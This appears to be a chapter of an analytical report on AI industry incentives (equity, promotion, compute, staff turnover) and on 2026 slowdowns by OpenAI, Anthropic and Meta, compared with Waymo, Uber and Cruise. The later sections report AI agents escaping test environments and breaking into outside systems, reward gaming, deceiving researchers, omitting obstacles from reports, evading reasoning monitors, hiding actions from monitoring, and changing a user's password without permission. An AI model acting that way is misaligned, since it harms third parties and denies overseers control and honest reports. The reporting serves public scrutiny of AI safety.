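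Staff might come to prefer speed, or go along with it, because of how they are paid and promoted. Their shares gain value as the company grows, and managers can more easily reward staff for a launch than for preventing a harm. Computing capacity may go to the teams that promise progress. People who want more caution may leave, leaving colleagues who are more comfortable with the pace.

### Shares in the company

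AI developers pay researchers partly in shares that vest over time, so an employee who leaves early loses the unvested shares. Suppose an engineer with $4 million in shares thinks that eight more weeks of testing would lower the company's value by 5%, but would also cut the chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless from 1% to 0.5%. The delay would cost her $200,000, while the lower risk would be worth only $20,000 to her as a shareholder. She may also care about the people a disaster would hurt, but her shares give her a reason to hope that the tests are unnecessary.

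Engineers rarely decide when a model comes out, so their shares affect release dates only if they can influence the people who do. OpenAI's staff showed that kind of influence in November 2023. On the 17th, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

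The staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit board could defend that position, but it was alarming for employees who expected to sell shares within weeks. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

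An employee told Business Insider the following month that a group of longtime staff, who had the most money at stake, drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on a Sunday night to ask them to sign. Hardly anyone had wanted to work for Microsoft. But staff had reasons besides money to sign. The board had explained very little, many employees were loyal to Altman, and refusing must have been awkward once most colleagues had agreed. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted as a director to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return.

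It is also unclear whether the board was trying to slow OpenAI down. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's inquiry, the directors hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The inquiry produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, so outsiders can't check this. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Most of the staff may simply have been defending their company. Even so, a future board that wants to overrule OpenAI's executives about safety now knows that the staff could side against it.

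Shares can also affect what people say after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released former staff from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

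The threat may have worked without OpenAI carrying it out, because most people would hesitate to risk that much money for the right to complain. If so, colleagues and regulators would have heard less about why people left. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks. The Hill reported that six of the 13 signed anonymously.

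Jacob Coxon gave up shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He told Axios that he had been there for four months and that shares begin to vest after six (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He said that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept a financial interest in the industry, but leaving two months before his Anthropic shares began to vest makes his stated reasons more believable. His case shows that shares don't stop everyone from leaving, but nobody knows how many people stay because of them, since those people seldom say so.

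### Credit for launches and results

A manager deciding whom to promote can see what a launch team achieved much more clearly than what testers achieved. A launch has a date and a team that can claim credit for it, while testers can't prove that a fault they caught would have done any harm. Researchers who may want to change jobs also need results that other employers recognise. A company could reward speed in this way even if every manager believed that safety was important.

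AI developers publish little about how they decide promotions and bonuses, so the best measurements come from other kinds of work. *Race to the Bottom* (2025), by the economists Hill and Stein, studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Biologists deposit their structures in the public Protein Data Bank, which records when they collected the data, when they submitted the result, and objective measures of quality, such as how finely the data resolve the structure.

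Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract. Proteins with more potential drew more competing teams. Those teams rushed, finishing the structures faster but at lower quality.

To test whether important proteins have lower-quality structures because they are harder to study, Hill and Stein looked separately at researchers in large consortia who determine many structures systematically and whose jobs depend less on publishing first. The link between importance and low quality was weaker among them, which suggests that the race for credit caused much of the loss in quality.

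In a companion study, *Scooped!* (2025), Hill and Stein measured the effects of losing a race. A team that lost was 2.5% less likely to publish its work and 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and it received about 20% fewer citations. These penalties are modest, and the structural biologists they surveyed expected worse, so scientists were hurrying partly to avoid a loss that they overestimated.

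Like the biologists, AI researchers are skilled people who want to be first with a result and can finish sooner by checking less. But a poor protein structure hurts few people, and another team can improve it later. The biologists' quality scores are also public, whereas outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer tested a model well, so concern for reputation may restrain AI developers even less than it restrains biologists. The study doesn't isolate teams that knew they were ahead, so it is better evidence of the effect of having rivals than of how a leader spends its lead.

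*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) examines an experiment at a large American bank, which moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on how much they lent. Others stayed on a salary, and the paper compares how the two groups changed. Officers on the new scheme became 31% more likely to approve a loan, their loans were 15% larger, and their borrowers were 28% more likely to default. If 50 of every 1,000 loans would otherwise have defaulted, a 28% increase would raise that number to 64.

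Like AI testers, the loan officers judged risks that their managers couldn't fully see. But a bank learns within a year or so which loans have failed, and it bears the losses itself, so it can change its pay scheme. An AI developer may never learn which skipped test would have found a problem, and much of the harm could fall on other people. The officers also earned more with each loan, whereas one early release changes a typical engineer's income very little. The study is therefore a better guide to the effect of paying bonuses for launches than to the effect of owning shares.

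Employers can also change pay and performance reviews to reward caution. After hackers broke into Microsoft's systems, the company announced in 2024 that it would make security part of every employee's performance review and tie some executive pay to it. Preventing a catastrophe is harder to reward than computer security, because companies have less experience of measuring it.

### Who gets the computing capacity

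Researchers at a frontier developer need chips for nearly all their work, and chips are scarce. A team that wants to train a better model can estimate how much the model's scores will improve. A safety team may need months to learn whether its idea works, and even a successful idea may produce no sales. A manager who judges both requests by expected results could give almost all the chips to the first team without deciding that safety matters less.

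OpenAI tried to protect safety research from this competition. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by then. Six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The team received a much smaller amount from the regular computing budget, according to Quartz's account of the Fortune report. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

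The promise was so vague that it was hard to prove OpenAI had broken it. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI never explained whether the team would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. If OpenAI meant the last, it could have claimed to be on schedule in 2024. But it dissolved the team that May, after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike resigned.

When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" there. He said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing capacity and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. Goldman (2024) quotes his closing appeal to OpenAI's staff, in which he asked them to act with appropriate gravity and said he believed they could "ship" the needed cultural change. He evidently thought that ordinary employees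 could still influence the company.

OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research organisation. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes takes the idea seriously but says critics have good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building models may influence them more than a separate team can. But they lose their separate budget, and once a promised share is merged into the general budget, nobody outside the company can see how much of it is left.

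Of the four staff mechanisms, competition for chips has the strongest documented case, because OpenAI's promise was public and several people described what followed. But OpenAI's leaders made the decisions, not researchers who wanted to go faster. ChatGPT's success had also made chips more valuable for serving customers, so competition for users may have caused the refusals.

### Who leaves and who stays

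Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers want it to be more careful. If half of them leave and only one in ten of their replacements agrees with them, the group shrinks to about 16 or 17, even though nobody has changed their mind. The smaller group may find it harder to win arguments, which could lead more people to leave.

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 were left (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). He was a critic who had already left, so he may not have known about every move within the company. Fortune (2024) had earlier reported that newer staff often came from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier employees had come from AI research or safety communities. A company with a fast-growing business would hire more salespeople anyway, so its culture would have changed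 even without the departures.

In an earlier departure, Amodei's group left OpenAI to found Anthropic. OpenAI lost people who wanted it to be able to stop racing, and it now had a strong new competitor. In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's first investment, Amodei had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands, headed by the Charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* recounts that Amodei then found that the agreement would let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman says he doesn't remember the confrontation that followed.

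Cautious people who leave one developer often join another. Jan Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Departures can therefore move cautious people between companies without making the industry less cautious. If the beliefs of staff were the main cause of haste, a company that attracted the most cautious people should be noticeably slower than the rest. Anthropic has attracted many of them and still released almost as many models in 2026 as OpenAI.

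Before he resigned, Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, which makes models more capable, rather than on a safety team. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, he wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

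Two of his colleagues publicly supported parts of his account while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought the companies kept going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

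If Marks is right, the staff who remain at Anthropic after the departures don't think the danger is small. They seem to have accepted the argument about careless rivals, which can keep a frightened researcher working hard on the next model. Coxon told Axios that the company sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead. But he also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about safety steps it might skip later, so his resignation is weak evidence that it had already skipped any.

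### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees' open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI. It had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and by September Nolan put the total above 1,300. The signatories didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

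The signatories included company leaders and people who train the models, and they seem to take the risks seriously. A copy of the list saved by a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes Amodei, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. It also includes Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, and David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI. Joseph wrote that models were doing more of his team's work every month and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society. Clyde said he felt "quite afraid" of every path that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

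But most employees didn't sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces one person's estimates that 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, based on the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. In November 2023, more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the letter to bring back Altman, which included a threat to resign.

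The comparison is unfair in some ways. By 2026 OpenAI had grown to more than ten times its 2023 size and employed many people who had nothing to do with training models. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior staff, and employees had no emergency to respond to. But signing was fairly safe, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The difference suggests that OpenAI's staff found it easier to unite to save the company than to ask for the means to slow it down. The higher share at Anthropic is what one would expect if worried people had been moving there.

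We can also learn little from the letter about conflict between staff and executives, because many executives were on the same side as staff. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An employer is unlikely to help write a petition that demands anything painful of it.

The signatories also had better reasons for addressing a government. The letter says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Saul Reynolds-Haertle, an engineer at Anthropic, commented beside his signature, "We can't do this unless everyone does." A petition to Anthropic couldn't slow Google or a Chinese developer, and no SpaceXAI employees seem to have been prominent among the signatories. A government could also check that companies were keeping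 to an agreement.

Competition law is another obstacle to cooperation on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the possibility of a competition case can deter companies from cooperating, even if the worry turns out to be unfounded. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher, listed competition law among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown.

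But these reasons apply only to slowing the whole industry. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks every company is badly underinvesting in alignment and would itself benefit from moving resources into it, even if this slowed its progress a little. Employees could ask for that without a treaty or a change in the law, and OpenAI's 2023 promise shows that an employer can at least be persuaded to announce it. Coxon, who had signed the letter, later urged researchers at the companies to "call for different conditions".

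By November 2026 some employees were blaming their leaders more directly. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Researchers and employees who knew about the unreleased models feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees of frontier companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

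These accounts are anonymous, and they describe what people fear executives will do, not a release that executives forced through. They are also hard to reconcile with Marks's view that senior staff worry more. Both could be true if executives worry a lot but still think they have to continue. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but chose milder words for the press, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. A junior researcher who hears only the milder version could easily conclude that executives aren't worried.

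The accounts count against the idea that shares make employees push for speed. People at both companies told a reporter about dangers that could lower the value of their own shares, and employees who put their shares first would have kept quiet. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for only a short time, fell below their initial price before the market opened on the day the article came out, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The fall may have had other causes, and two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the workforce.

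In two known disputes over releases, the pressure for speed came from executives. Google's reviewers recommended blocking Bard, and members of OpenAI's safety team complained about the rushed tests of GPT-4o. Employees who wanted to release sooner would have had little reason to complain to a journalist, so the record probably exaggerates how cautious staff are as a group. Still, reporters have found much more evidence of executives setting early dates than of researchers demanding them.

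Staff seem to contribute to speed mostly by staying and doing excellent work for a company whose pace worries them. Some now want their employers to keep the most powerful models inside the company. This would delay releases, but it wouldn't stop developers from using those models to build the next ones. When Axios asked about these fears, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

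## When leading developers have slowed down

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Staff who want their employers to keep powerful models inside the company can cite this as a precedent. The limited release was one of several times that year when a leading developer slowed some part of its work, and these cases can be used to test explanations of why leaders usually hurry.

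### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to security researchers, saying the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. It had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) accepted that reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

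No public accident came before the decision, and no rule required it. Anthropic attributed it to the model's "large increase in capabilities". A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes a statement in the same document that the decision did not stem from the requirements of the company's safety framework. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its own rules required, and it was also free to reverse the decision.

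General customers waited about two months. In June Anthropic released the next version in two forms. Everyone could buy Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Only a small number of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards.

If Anthropic was ahead that spring, its lead was internal. OpenAI had the public lead and didn't wait, releasing GPT-5.5 in April. Anthropic could also sell Claude Opus 4.8, which it released normally. It was short of computing capacity, so it might have struggled to serve Mythos to everyone even if it had wanted to.

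The boundaries of the restriction are also debatable. Another LessWrong post, *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, argues that partners were using the model well before 7 April and that Anthropic should have counted this as a deployment.

### OpenAI's summer of pauses

OpenAI first paused after its agents had done harm. In July they broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn a reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

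OpenAI announced all this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is the company's own account of its sacrifice, but it has some earlier support. Nearly two weeks before, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

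The Axios article was about a second reason to slow down. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model is at that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards during development of such a model, so OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

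OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and disclosed that the large training run had restarted on 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, but limited its advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would have released Astra otherwise.

OpenAI also published evidence that its work had improved the model. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed these tests itself, based on its recent incident.

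It isn't clear that OpenAI was ahead. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at cyber work, but Anthropic had Mythos 5. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore slowed down without a promise from its main rival to do the same, contrary to the claim that nobody can pause alone. But the pause was short, and work on customer products continued.

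On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the pause to set teams of agents to attack its own defences. Some agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had used.

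Work resumed on 1 October, but the public didn't learn this until 23 October. The day before, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So outsiders haven't confirmed that the pause solved the problems.

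### Anthropic's pause, and an earlier one nobody saw

Anthropic also had incidents during testing. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case from its own tests. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal cyber tests too. It also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, though some environments still needed a manual review, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

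If "several weeks" means at least three, the pause must have begun by about 10 August, so it was already under way when Anthropic said that it didn't need one. Both statements can be true, because closing some training environments isn't the same as pausing a whole model. But a rival that relied on Anthropic's public position would have thought the company was moving faster than it was.

The same post describes slowdowns that outsiders hadn't noticed. In February Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments and readmitted those only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability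 and privacy, and its product teams stopped building most new features.

Those decisions came before Anthropic had any public incident, so the cases that reach the news probably make slowdowns look more dependent on accidents than they are. The freeze was also partly in Anthropic's commercial interest, since a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks is a worse product. It wasn't enough, however, as Anthropic admitted in a later review that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour as serious as July's.

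### The release OpenAI cancelled

In late September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, acted beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done, but did not name any published threshold that the model had crossed.

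The cancellation was a smaller setback for OpenAI than the headlines suggested. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Anthropic and Google both released major models in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about 50 days after the cancellation became public and days before Anthropic's shares began trading, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

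The replacement is the best check on what the cancellation achieved, and the results are mixed. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety assessment, which found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The way GPT-6.1 reported its work was one of the two faults OpenAI had given for holding it back. The new model was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. GPT-6.1 may have been far worse on all of this, and the seven-week delay may have been worthwhile, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI hasn't published the same results for it.

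### Meta's agent

Mark Zuckerberg wrote on 15 September that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. Muse is an agent, an app that carries out tasks for a user in other programs, and it now runs on Meta's Muse Spark model. Some coverage, such as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), mistakenly called Muse itself a model.

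Meta had a version of its AI agent that it could have released by April, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent*. But in tests with employees, the agent sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites, and Meta kept working on it until September. The delay of about five months was the longest of the year, though Meta wasn't leading in AI models at the time.

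The end of the delay is better documented than its beginning. In August an agent from Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, was becoming popular. Three people with knowledge of a meeting that month said that Zuckerberg, fearing he would lose a competitive edge, declared Muse ready despite the risks. In a recent test, Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta released Muse on 8 September and disputes that Instinct was the reason.

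These sources are anonymous, but their account fits the dates. It suggests that Meta's caution lasted until another company had a popular product of the same kind. Releasing Muse gave Meta the early lead in such agents, and it used that lead to spend millions on advertising. OpenAI announced a competing agent three weeks later, at about the time it was cancelling GPT-6.1.

### What the cases share

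| Case in 2026 | How long | Did an incident come first? | Had it crossed a published threshold? | What the company could sell meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, general release | About two months | No | No | Claude Opus models |
| OpenAI, some training, July–August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Yes | Possibly, for Astra | GPT-5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, some development and release | 27 days from warning to release | Yes, with other models | Yes | GPT-5.6 |
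| Anthropic, riskier training, August | Several weeks | Yes | No | Fable 5 |
| OpenAI, frontier training, September | 11 days | Yes | No | GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, release | Cancelled, successor after 50 days | Only in internal tests | None named | GPT-6 Astra |
| Muse, release | About five months | Only in internal tests | None named | Meta's other products |

The last column is the most consistent. In every case the company could keep earning money from something it considered safer, and for OpenAI and Anthropic that was usually a model close to the best on the market. This fits the argument that competition for users makes developers rush, because a company loses much less by holding back one product when it has another good one to sell.

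Published thresholds clearly mattered in only one case, Astra. OpenAI's framework required safeguards, and OpenAI applied the rule before it was certain that the model had crossed the threshold. In the other cases, the companies used their own judgement and sometimes went further than their rules required.

Legal and political exposure is harder to assess because it was growing for every developer at the same time. OpenAI told the White House that it would delay Astra while the government was setting up a voluntary review of new models. Zuckerberg cited the liability that companies face when their models cause harm. The US government also intervened directly, with export controls that cut off access to Mythos 5 for a while. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval. Officials may also have influenced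 the voluntary pauses, but a company that has just had an embarrassing incident has several reasons to be careful, and the timing doesn't show which of them led it to pause.

Keeping staff was another reason for OpenAI's August pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without it. The head of safety systems and several others who had led safety work had already left. Their departures may have made the remaining staff less cautious on average, but may also have pushed executives to act on safety.

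The developers that slowed down didn't all have a comfortable lead. OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level when they did it, and Meta was behind. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to be more careful when they were ahead and had just played Safe, but the companies' decisions depended more on what their own models had done. The usual lead of about 12 weeks may still have limited how long they stopped. Every developer except Meta was back at work, or had a new model on sale, in less time than that.

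### Stopping training or limiting release

Limiting a release protects the public from misuse but barely slows the developer's own research. While most customers were waiting for Mythos Preview, Anthropic was using it heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks. A limited release also makes the model harder to distill, which gives a company in a race some reason to choose this form of caution.

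It also wouldn't have prevented the July incidents, because the agents involved were in tests, not in customers' hands. Alan Chan of GovAI argues that developers often run models internally without the safeguards they put on public versions, and that this may have contributed to some of the incidents (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Pausing training or internal use deals with that danger, but it also delays the next model.

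OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or 30% of a 12-week lead. This overstates how much time it gave up, since smaller training runs continued in August. The new monitoring may slow OpenAI for longer. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing capacity needed for the work being monitored, so the same chips would do about 17% less of that work for as long as the monitoring continues. A rival that does without it gains a small advantage every day.

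OpenAI and Anthropic both said their August pauses affected reinforcement learning. Anthropic later delayed its next pretraining run, which was a bigger step because it put off a whole generation of models. Anthropic's competitors announced nothing similar.

### Two readings

Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a committee of British MPs that GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't progressed enough on alignment. He said the cancellation was evidence that "we are not racing to the bottom" (LBC, *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). Altman had already told Axios that he expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026).

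Sceptics note that the company paused twice in three months, each time after a model had escaped. The second escape came 17 days after the Altman interview appeared. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Nolan also suggests that the two companies were competing to look careful without slowing so much that they lost customers. In Mills (2026), *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, critics say that the trillions of dollars at stake will always outweigh the push for safety.

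Academics who responded to the cancellation took a middle position. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed it but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

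The cancelled release is better evidence for OpenAI's reading than either pause. That model had hurt no outsider, and the company gave up a product it had planned to sell while it was negotiating with investors. The pauses are closer to what any business does after an accident. Even so, OpenAI lost less than two months, and it alone judged whether the replacement was good enough. Sceptics would find it harder to explain why a developer stopped for longer than its lead was likely to last when no incident had prompted it. No developer has done that with a frontier model since Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022.

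### Waymo, Uber and Cruise

Baronchelli's comparison with cars has a real counterpart in the development of driverless cars. Companies had to decide how much to test the cars before putting them on public roads, and some were further ahead than others when they decided.

In March 2018, Uber's self-driving cars were well behind Waymo's. Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to travel 13 miles between human interventions, according to company documents obtained by The New York Times, while Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, had averaged about 5,600 miles in California. That month, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's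 built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and some months earlier had cut the number of staff in each car from two to one. The Board concluded that the probable cause was the failure of the operator, who was looking at her phone, to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed.

After the crash, Uber stopped its road tests for about nine months, and it sold its self-driving business in 2020. Toyota and Nvidia also suspended tests, but Waymo carried on. An accident at one AI developer has also made another more careful, as OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own.

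Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, was closer to the front. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise was expanding quickly into other cities, and General Motors had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

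Cruise's handling of the regulators did as much damage as the crash. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to show officials a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging. The firm found no proof that they meant to deceive anyone, but criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise later admitted to US prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

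Waymo had the longest lead and was the most patient. It opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020, more than a decade after the project began, and then added cities one by one. By September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's own analysis, they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places, though companies must report such crashes to a federal regulator. But in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had been passing stopped school buses.

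Three companies are too few to establish that a lead makes a developer careful, and Waymo had a rich parent that could wait for revenue. Its lead was also much more durable than any in AI, where competitors can catch up by questioning a leader's model and copying its answers. Mistakes had different consequences too. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, and Cruise never got its robotaxi business back, while OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training after both of its pauses in 2026.
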